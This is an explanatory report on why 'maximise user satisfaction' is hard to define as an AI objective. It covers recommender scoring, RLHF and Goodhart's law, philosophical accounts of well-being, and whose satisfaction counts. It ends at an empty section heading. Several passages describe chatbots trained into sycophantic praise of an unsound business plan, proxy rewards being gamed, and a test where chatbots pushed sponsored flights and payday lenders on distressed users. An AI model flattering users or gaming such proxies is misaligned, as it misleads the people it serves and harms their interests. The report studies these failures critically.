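# Why "maximise user satisfaction" is hard to define as an AI objective

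## What the goal says and how AI systems are trained on it

"Maximise user satisfaction" is a goal that developers set, in one wording or another, for AI systems that deal directly with people. These include recommender systems, which choose and rank the videos, posts or products a person sees, as YouTube's homepage does, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in text. Training either kind of system requires a number to maximise, so developers have to choose one that stands for user satisfaction. Most of the difficulty with the goal comes from that choice.

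### Where the goal appears

The goal of maximising user satisfaction is older than today's chatbots. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to grade spoken dialogue agents, programs that answered questions such as when the evening train leaves Turin for Milan. The top box in its diagram of objectives reads "maximize user satisfaction", but the text defines the agent's overall goal as maximising "an objective related to usability" and treats users' ratings as an outward sign of usability. Later writers dropped this distinction. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to programmers working with an AI coding assistant, and states without qualification the framework's premise that a dialogue system's primary objective is to maximise user satisfaction.

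The method itself starts with a survey. People carry out set tasks with the agent and then rate it. The evaluators work out how well each conversation conveyed the information the task required, as a score κ (kappa) that is 1 for complete success and 0 for what chance alone would give. They also count costs, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

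Performance = α·N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here the cᵢ are the costs, α and the wᵢ are the weights, and N puts every quantity on a common scale. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for sixteen users, in which success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. Agent A does the task better (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but agent B scores higher overall, 0.44 to −0.44, because its conversations need fewer repairs. Because the data are invented, this result is not evidence about real users, and the gap between the agents falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But it shows that the formula can rank a less accurate agent higher if repairs annoy users enough.

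Once researchers have the weights, they can use the formula to predict users' ratings instead of asking for them. When Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted the formula to 32 conversations with the coding assistant, short replies and a proactive manner predicted satisfaction, but task success dropped out of the formula. They warn developers against optimising an agent on the fitted formula, because doing so would make wrong answers more convincing.

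Companies also refer to user satisfaction when they describe their goals. In April 2025, after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. That August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company added that it also watches whether people come back. These companies appear to have other goals as well. The training signals listed in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. In practice, satisfaction is one of several training signals, and developers must also choose how much weight to give it.

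### How a recommender ranks items

The basic recipe, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes it, is to predict a score for every pairing of a user with an item and show the items with the highest scores. X, formerly Twitter, is the best place to see the details because it has published much of its code. When it released its scoring formula in 2023, no major social media platform had done so before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

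When somebody opens X's For You feed, the system first gathers candidates, roughly 1,500 posts in the 2023 version that Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed. A model then predicts, for each post, the probability that this particular user will reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

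S = Σₖ wₖpₖ

In this sum, pₖ is the predicted probability of response k, and wₖ is the weight of that response. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Filters remove posts that are stale, unsafe or already seen, and the rest appear in order of score, with advertisements mixed in.

Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 2% chance of replying to post A, a 3% chance of reposting it and a 20% chance of liking it. For post B, a cheerful photograph, the chances are 0.5%, 5% and 40%. Counting only those three responses, A scores 0.40 and B about 0.32, so A ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, A falls to 0.23 and B to about 0.28, so B now ranks higher even though the predictions about the user have not changed. Li and Gao rightly distinguish predicting reactions,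 which is forecasting, from the weights, which are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth.

Outsiders usually cannot see that judgement. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. Most of these gaps are in the parts that filter and rank.

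All the responses in X's formula are forms of engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks and replies. A platform can also use stated satisfaction, meaning what users report when asked, in the same kind of formula. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Most people never fill in the survey, so to measure satisfaction YouTube relies largely on a model trained to predict the answers they would have given. It combines these predictions with clicks, watch time, shares and likes.

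### How a chatbot is trained on human feedback

A chatbot has no fixed stock of items to rank. It writes its answers, so training has to change what it tends to write. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the recipe to large language models in 2022. It runs like this:

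1. Engineers take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
3. People compare the responses and pick the better one, or rate them with stars or thumbs.
4. Engineers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgements. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y).
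5. That number becomes the reward, the quantity that training makes as high as possible. The chatbot writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The fourth step usually rests on an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out compactly. It ties the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ to the gap between their rewards:

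P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of people prefer the first answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The rewards can therefore be used to rank two answers, but not to tell whether either is good.

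In the fifth step the chatbot, written π, maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and responses. KL measures how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Engineers include this penalty to limit how much the chatbot changes in order to score well, because the preference model is only a rough guide to what people prefer.

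Developers of production systems repeat this loop, updating the preference data and the reward models as they go (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They can also use feedback from the public instead of paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart reactions that people leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart, then added that prediction to the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the heart prediction had 0, 0.1 or 0.3 across three versions of the chatbot. The team calls the heart a practical proxy and explicitly does not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

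### The business plan, proxies and Goodhart's law

This report uses one example throughout. A user asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound, but the plan is unsound. If the chatbot praises it, she gives the answer five stars, goes ahead and loses her savings. If the chatbot criticises it, she gives the answer three stars, drops the idea and keeps her money.

If 88% of users in her position prefer the praise, the preference model learns a reward gap of about 2 in its favour. Suppose the starting model praised such plans half the time. Under the formula above, the optimal chatbot praises them 88% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.5. The raters were sincere, the preference model predicted their preferences correctly, and the update moved the chatbot towards answers with higher reward, yet the chatbot now gives more people the answer that costs them their savings.

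The stars are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. That is presumably benefit, meaning how much better off she is because of the system, whether or not she notices. (Whether "satisfaction" includes benefit is a separate question about the word.) *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes a true objective r*, which nobody observes, from a proxy reward r̃. Developers build r̃ from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, and training uses only r̃.

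Proxies are common and many work well enough, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises the measure itself. The idea comes from monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart saw statistical regularities collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

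Early in a chatbot's training, answers with a higher reward are mostly better answers. Harder optimisation moves the chatbot towards unusual answers that were rare or absent in the preference model's training data, and the scores for these answers depend on surface features that used to go along with quality. The business plan is a simpler case. Even before optimisation, the answer that earns more stars is worse for the user's savings, and optimisation only makes that answer more common.

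Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and its severity depends on the errors in the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the true goal takes extreme values with how often the proxy's error does. Picking the highest-scoring option still tends to give a good one when extreme values of the goal are more common. But when extreme errors are more common, the top scorers are increasingly options whose scores are inflated by error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Nobody can tell which case applies to "user satisfaction" until someone defines it.

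### The goal as a formula

Written out in full, the goal is to choose the system's behaviour π so as to maximise

E[ Σᵢ Σₜ s(i, t) ]

This objective is the satisfaction score s of user i at time t, added up over all users and times and averaged over possible outcomes. Every symbol in it stands for a decision that the phrase "maximise user satisfaction" leaves open.

The score s could be a star rating, a heart, a feeling, or something closer to benefit, and published definitions differ. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) uses a version of the formula, with a satisfaction score for each user over time and a "global satisfaction" for all users. It measures satisfaction by how close the recommended content is to the user's existing opinion, on the reasoning that confirmation bias drives engagement. By this measure, videos about the flat Earth would be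 the best recommendations for someone who believes in it. YouTube acknowledges that such viewers may report being very satisfied with these videos, but says it still does not want to recommend them.

Another definition contradicts itself. A prompt in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instructs an AI judge to predict, from one to five, how satisfied the user will be with a chatbot's reply. Its scoring guide reserves the lowest score for replies that fail to meet the user's needs, including misleading ones, but a user can be delighted by a misleading reply. The judge would have to give the praise for the business plan a five as a prediction of satisfaction but a one under the guide.

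The user i in the formula is the person who rates the answer, here the woman with the plan. Her family, who also live on the savings, and whoever lends her money do not rate it, so the formula leaves them out unless a designer adds them.

The time t at which the user gives her rating can reverse the result. At the end of the chat, she gives the praise five stars and the criticism three. Suppose that two years later she gives the praise one star and the criticism five. The criticism then has the higher total across the two dates, with eight stars to six. Developers mostly have the first rating, because it arrives in seconds.

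Adding up users' ratings can favour flattery over honest advice. Suppose a hundred users share business plans, ninety sound and ten unsound, and everyone gives praise five stars and criticism three. A chatbot that praises every plan collects 500 stars, while one that praises the ninety and criticises the ten collects 480. Ten people's savings are at stake, but the totals differ by only 4%, which a slightly warmer tone elsewhere could make up. With these scores, judging each chatbot by its least satisfied user would also favour the flatterer, whose lowest rating is five stars, over the honest chatbot, whose lowest is three.

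## Three meanings of satisfaction

"Satisfaction" has at least three meanings, and an AI system would behave differently depending on which one its developers had in mind. A person can feel satisfied, she can judge that something was satisfactory, or her wishes can be satisfied, meaning that they come true.

Felt satisfaction is a pleasant state of mind, such as contentment or delight. It varies in strength and duration, so a system that maximised it would try to give users as much pleasure as possible for as long as possible. In the example of the unsound business plan, praise brings the woman a few months of delight and then years of worry about money, while criticism spoils her afternoon. Praise gives her more pleasure during the chat, but criticism probably gives her more over her whole life.

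Judged satisfaction is a person's verdict that something went well, by whatever standard they apply. Star ratings and surveys record these verdicts. A favourable verdict doesn't require pleasure, since a patient can be satisfied with a root canal without enjoying it. A system that maximised judged satisfaction would try to bring about favourable verdicts, but these can depend on when the person is asked. The woman judges praise to be better than criticism at the end of the chat, but reverses that verdict two years later.

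A wish is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, even if she feels nothing and doesn't know about it. Someone who wants her house to stay standing while she is abroad gets her wish every day without thinking about it. A system that maximised fulfilled wishes would try to fulfil as many as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The woman with the plan wants to hear that it is good, to know whether it is sound, and to own a business that survives. Praise fulfils only the first wish, while criticism fulfils the second and saves her money, but no answer can make this plan succeed. The system would therefore have to decide how much each wish counts.

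Philosophers have long debated related notions under the heading of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Judged satisfaction is not a separate category in this scheme, but psychologists often measure happiness by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives.

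The dispute matters to developers because they presumably hope that satisfied users are better off. If some kind of satisfaction can increase without making the user better off, a system that maximises it can score perfectly without helping her.

### Felt satisfaction and the experience machine

Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, measured pleasure by its intensity and duration. If u(t) is how pleasant moment t is, with pain counting as negative, the quantity to maximise is the sum of u(t) over a life. This leaves unclear what u measures. Parfit denied that any one feeling is common to quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. He thought an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while having it. On this account, which he called Preference-Hedonism, Freud was better off refusing painkillers near the end of his life, because he preferred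 thinking in torment to confused euphoria. A system that followed Parfit's account would have to find out which experiences users preferred to be having, rather than score users by how cheerful they sounded.

On either account, only what goes on in the user's mind counts. Nozick (1974) tested that idea with a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate a person's brain so that he seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while he floats in a tank with electrodes attached. He chooses the experiences beforehand, but once inside he believes they are really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse for three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has long floated in a tank is not brave, kind or any other sort of person. They also want contact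 with a reality deeper than what people can build.

The argument against hedonism goes like this:

1. If feelings alone determine how good a life is for the person living it, then a life on the machine is at least as good for him as any real life that feels no better.
2. Most people judge that a life on the machine would be worse for them.
3. The best explanation of this judgement is that something besides feelings, such as contact with reality, is good for people.
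4. So feelings alone probably do not determine how good a life is.

The argument relies on an appeal to the best explanation because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the fact that most people value reality does not prove that reality is valuable. Critics therefore look for other explanations of why people refuse to enter the machine, and they have found several candidates.

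When the philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people about Nozick's experience machine, only 16% said they would plug in. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter version of the case, and 71% refused. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonist's reason. *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us* (Rawlette, 2010) makes the general point that an author can't remove people's worries just by telling them to ignore them.

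People may also just prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking participants to imagine that they were already on a machine and could leave. Half preferred to stay when their real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco, and 87% preferred to stay when it was in a maximum security prison. Weijers then tried to remove this preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine.

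Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that Boris's choice is not only about reality, because the machine also offers him much more pleasure. Someone could value reality and still value that much pleasure more. Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people to choose. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. A consistent hedonist should think that the choice makes no difference, and only one of the 73 said so. The surveys suggest that many people would give up contact with reality for enough pleasure but that few consider it worthless, whereas a system that maximised felt satisfaction would give contact with reality no weight.

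In 1989 Nozick added an example without a machine, which is closer to what a flattering chatbot could do. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire his work and mock it behind his back, that his wife has secret affairs, and that his children detest him. Nozick observed that few parents would wish such a life on a child, however good it felt. The man enjoys these things because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real.

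The business plan is an easier case for the hedonist because the woman finds out, so a hedonist can condemn the praise by adding up her feelings over the following years. The harder case is a man who shows his poems only to a chatbot and dies believing them excellent because it told him so. If honest comments would have given him less pleasure over his lifetime, a hedonist has to say that the false praise was better for him.

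Some hedonists accept this and explain why it sounds wrong. Their best reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a game or a book. People who care about friendship and achievement for their own sake end up happier. So hedonists have reason to encourage caring about these things, and people with that habit would recoil from the machine even if only feelings mattered. This reply is consistent with Rowland's experiment, since people who care about reality for its own sake would choose it when the pleasure is equal. But the reply only weakens the evidence against hedonism and gives no reason to believe it. To argue for hedonism, Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, relies on the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or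 harm a being only if it affects what that being experiences. Anyone who thinks the secretly despised artist is unlucky will reject the principle, and neither side has an argument that should move the other.

### Judged satisfaction and memory

People usually judge an experience after it is over, so their judgement depends on how they remember it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the pleasure or pain of each moment "experienced utility" and the evaluation that people give afterwards "remembered utility". Experienced utility is the same as felt satisfaction, and remembered utility is a form of judged satisfaction. His experiments showed that one experience can have higher experienced utility than another but lower remembered utility.

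In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent the same 60 seconds at 14 °C and then 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. The long trial therefore involved all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds of it. Yet when asked which trial they wanted to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. Most of them also said, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall. Their choices depended on how much relief they had felt at the end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point meter, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat without the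 meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explained this by the way memory condenses an experience. People's verdicts roughly follow the average of the worst moment and the last one, and mostly ignore how long the experience lasted. In an earlier study that they describe, participants saw discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The series 2, 5, 8, 4 contains more total discomfort than 2, 5, 8 (19 versus 15), but the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 versus 8). Participants judged the longer episode much less unpleasant. Pleasant experiences follow the same pattern. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and gruesome film clips in a short version and one three times as long. Length had no separate effect on how people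 rated a clip afterwards.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a trial of whether doctors could use this. The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the modified procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. Chance could explain that gap, though it became statistically significant after adjustment for the patients' medical history, their reason for having the procedure and what the doctors had found.

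The colonoscopy trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will choose more pain. The modified procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, and its average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so total pain was about the same in both groups. The trial also suggests that memory of pain depends on more than the worst and last moments. Average pain during the procedure predicted remembered discomfort better than either the worst moment or the last few minutes did, though remembered discomfort depended little on duration.

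Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students who chose the long trial made a mistake. The long trial was the short trial with pain added at the end, which could only make it worse, and nothing the students said pointed to an advantage that made up for it. Endings may sometimes deserve extra weight. Nozick thought most people would give up some total happiness to have a life in which happiness rises rather than falls. That seems right about a career or a marriage but is hard to believe about 30 seconds in a tub of water, and Kahneman and colleagues doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after the first minute would refuse it. A stronger reason to question their conclusion is that memories have effects of their own, since a patient who remembers a colonoscopy as less unpleasant may come back for the next one. The better memory is then valuable because it helps catch cancer early, and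 a doctor who adds discomfort to improve the memory still has to show that the patient gains from it. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would consent to extra pain for a better memory, even though most people who had tried both versions would choose the longer one again.

The objective of maximising judged satisfaction would not account for the doctor's worry. Users could rate a chatbot that spent an hour on a problem and finished warmly higher than one that solved it in five minutes and stopped.

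Another weakness of verdicts is that they don't show whether an alternative would have been better. In one of Parfit's examples, a man can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays in and is glad he did, but he might have been just as glad, or gladder, if he had gone out. Likewise, a user's five-star rating of one answer doesn't show whether she would have preferred another that she didn't see.

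### Judged satisfaction and expectations

Customers also need a standard for their verdict, and they often use what they expected. In the classic account from consumer research, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980), satisfaction depends on the customer's expectation and on "disconfirmation", the gap between what she expected and what she got. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination supported the model.

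In the simplest version, where E is the expected quality, P is the quality the customer perceives, and a, b and c are constants, satisfaction is

S = a + b·E + c·(P − E)

which is the same as

S = a + c·P + (b − c)·E

Here, high expectations raise satisfaction directly, with weight b, because people tend to see what they expect to see. They also lower it, with weight c, because the product is judged against a higher standard. Lowering expectations therefore raises satisfaction only if c is greater than b. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.2, c is 0.6, and a customer perceives a quality of 6 whatever she expected. If she expected 8, her satisfaction is 0.4. If she expected 4, it is 2.0.

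Feelings may depend on expectations in a similar way. *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* (Shepperd and McNulty, 2002) sets out two rival predictions. According to decision affect theory, surprise makes bad outcomes feel worse and good outcomes feel better. According to consistency theories, even good surprises are unpleasant, because they show people that they cannot predict what will happen to them. If consistency theories were right, a company would gain little by promising less than it delivered.

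Low expectations help satisfaction only up to a point. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes that a customer who expects bad service and gets it is unlikely to be satisfied, and that researchers have proposed other standards of comparison, including what customers want, what they think is fair and what they are used to. But companies can change how satisfied customers are without changing the product. In *Don't try harder*, Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke describe a field experiment with 1,254 airline customers in which they prepared some customers in advance for service failures. When something went wrong, satisfaction fell less among the prepared customers. Preparing customers did not lower their satisfaction when nothing went wrong, which is why Mikolon and colleagues distinguish it from lowering expectations.

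The woman with the business plan expects to hear that it is sound, so criticism disappoints her. If the chatbot first mentioned that many new businesses fail, she might give the same criticism four stars instead of three. That warning is true and useful. But a system that maximised judged satisfaction would also open conversations by exaggerating how hard the question is, whenever doing so raised the ratings.

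### Fulfilled wishes, the stranger and the addict

Defining satisfaction as the fulfilment of wishes avoids some of these problems. The secretly despised artist wants real admiration and doesn't get it, so on this measure he is badly off however he feels. Parfit made the same point about anyone who strongly wants not to be deceived. If other people deceive him, his wish goes unfulfilled even if he never finds out. The experience machine is also a weaker objection to this definition, because most people want to live in the real world. But roughly one person in six in Weijers's survey wanted to plug in, and by this definition they would have a good life in the machine. Nozick would have disagreed, because he held that contact with reality is important whether or not people want it.

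In Parfit's own objection, he meets a stranger who has what doctors believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If every fulfilled wish benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. But it changes nothing in his life, and he finds it implausible that he is any better off. So some fulfilled wishes do not benefit the person who has them.

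Parfit's remedy was to count only wishes about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. On this view, if an exile's child dies in an avalanche and the exile never learns of it, the exile's own life has not gone worse. But if the child's life goes badly because of how the exile brought him up, it has, because the exile wanted to be a good parent. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, objects that this excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want many things for themselves, and a win seems to be a good thing in their lives even though the wish is about the team. He adds that nobody has found a generally accepted way to separate wishes about one's own life from other wishes. Developers would have the same trouble. A system that counted every wish would treat the stranger's recovery as a service to Parfit, while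 one that counted only wishes about the user's own life would ignore most of what she wants for other people.

Parfit also thought that adding up fulfilled wishes gives the wrong total. He imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on she wakes with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose brings neither pleasure nor pain, but going without soon becomes very painful. She has a free supply for life. She would rather not be an addict, but that wish is weaker than the one she wakes up with. His argument runs:

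1. If a life goes better the more its fulfilled wishes outweigh its unfulfilled ones, counted by strength, then the drug makes her life better.
2. The drug does not make her life better.
3. So adding up wishes by strength is the wrong way to measure how well a life goes.

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Give her morning desire a strength of 10 and her wish not to be an addict a strength of 3. Without the drug she scores 3 a day, because she is not an addict and does not want to be. With it she scores 10 − 3 = 7. A system that maximised this sum would inject her, and it would do better still with a drug that she craved twice a day. (Recommenders and chatbots can also change what people want, which raises problems of its own that a later section takes up.)

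Parfit showed that the problem can't be solved by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in great pain wants the pain to stop, but would rather not be in a position to want that, so ignoring his desire would imply that his pain is not bad for him. Parfit preferred to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, it is better for the addict to be free of the drug, because that is the addict's global preference. For the woman with the business plan, the same rule would count her global wish for financial security and ignore her local wish to hear something nice this afternoon.

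Heathwood defends the simple sum by challenging the addict example. Each morning the addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it, and still wants it while she gets it. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that someone wants while having it is pleasant. So the injection must be pleasant, and the case begins to look like a harmless daily coffee. Heathwood suspects that the example seems troubling largely because of the word "addict". His reply is effective against Parfit, but it has less force for anyone who thinks that people can crave things they do not enjoy, as many smokers say they do.

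### Wishes formed in ignorance

Fulfilling people's global preferences can also fail to give them the best life open to them, because they form those preferences with whatever information they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay because he has no idea what those other lives are like. Staying fulfils his preference about his whole life, yet he might well be better off as a gardener.

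Defenders of desire theories usually answer that the wishes that count are those people would have if they knew the relevant facts, an idea that a later section discusses as an objective for AI systems. This answer is awkward in the monk's case because he does not at present want to be a gardener, so making him one would fulfil none of his wishes. Anyone who says that it would benefit him anyway is, in the encyclopedia's view, no longer explaining benefit by fulfilled wishes. Aristotle saw the underlying difficulty when he wrote that desire follows opinion. People want things because they think them good, and they can be wrong about that.

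The woman with the business plan is easier to help than the monk. Her wish to go ahead rests on a false belief, but her wish for a business that survives does not, so a system could serve her by acting on the second wish instead. The monk has no wish about gardening that a system could act on.

Objective list theories avoid the problem because they don't define what is good for people by what they want. Parfit suggested that knowledge and developing one's abilities might be good for people whether or not they want them, and that being deceived or manipulated might be bad for them. On such a list, the chatbot's praise is bad for the woman whatever she feels, says or wants. Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Parfit ended with a compromise that partly answers this complaint. He suggested that what is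 good for someone may be to have knowledge, love or worthwhile activity while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them, or wanting and getting something else, would be worth little. If he was right, the woman gains little from accurate criticism that she resents and ignores, or from praise that she loves.

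## Whose satisfaction counts, when, and how it is added up

Developers who have settled on one meaning of satisfaction still have to decide whose satisfaction to measure, when to measure it, and how to combine the scores into one number. Two systems could both maximise users' verdicts and still behave very differently if their developers made these choices differently.

### Users, buyers and everyone else

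The buyer of an AI system and the people who use it can want different things. A school that buys a tutoring chatbot may want its pupils to learn how to work out their homework, while a pupil may just want the answers. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff may prefer that nobody asks about overtime pay, while an employee wants to know what she is owed. A developer can measure the buyer's satisfaction by counting renewed contracts, or the user's by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

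Advertisers can also pay for a chatbot, and their interests can change its advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve chatbots as assistants on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the chatbot could offer two comparable flights, a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and another at $500–700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In another test, the chatbots were instructed to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The downloadable models promoted the lenders in 96% of trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. In the flight test, asking for a neutral comparison table first cut sponsored recommendations to 1% for the downloadable models and 0% for the OpenAI models. But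 a traveller who doesn't know to ask for a table, and never hears of the cheaper flight, may be satisfied with the expensive one.

The law does little to settle whose interests a chatbot must serve. A doctor or a trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in someone else's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that chatbots have no such duty to their users, so one could put an advertiser's interests ahead of a user's without the user knowing.

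Some developers have written their own rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally sides with the business that deploys the model when that business and a user disagree. The business may limit the help that users get, but may not turn the model against their basic interests. Under that rule, an employer could tell the model not to discuss pay, but could not have it tell an employee that she is owed nothing. If she asked about her pay, the model would tell her that it can't help with that question, so that she could ask elsewhere.

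A chatbot also affects people who neither use it nor buy it. If a man asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for his car that hides a fault in the gearbox, he will be satisfied and the person who buys the car will not. Adding everyone affected to the sum, with equal weight, would address this but make the chatbot useless for haggling, because every $100 it saved the user would cost the seller $100, and the total would stay about the same. Anthropic instead limits Claude's conduct. It wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but not to represent their interests. That seems closer to what people expect of a human agent, though the objective is then no longer just to maximise satisfaction.

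### A minute, a month or a year

The pupil's opinion of her tutor, like the woman's opinion of the advice about her business plan, can reverse over time. Suppose that a minute after the chat, the pupil would give a plain answer five stars and a hint three. A month later, after an exam, she would give the plain answer two and the hint five. After a year, she barely remembers the chat and would give both three.

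Developers could combine ratings from different dates by giving later ones less weight, as economists do when they discount future income. Using the first two dates, the plain answer scores higher than the hint only if the rating after a minute counts more than 1.5 times as much as the rating after a month. The hint therefore scores higher if ratings lose 1% of their weight each day, but the plain answer does if they lose 2%, and few people have a firm view about which rate is right.

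Late ratings reflect more of the consequences, but they are harder to collect and interpret. Pupils who gave up on the tutor will not rate it, and an exam result depends on much besides one evening's homework. Early ratings can miss harm that builds up slowly. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes assistants that keep users engaged by validating judgements they ought to question, and notes that each reply can look helpful on its own. The same would be true of a tutor that hands over the answer every night for a year.

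However, optimising for satisfaction over a longer period is not always better for the user. Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing, but accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and an assistant that insisted on teaching her would be working toward a long-term goal she hasn't chosen.

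### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

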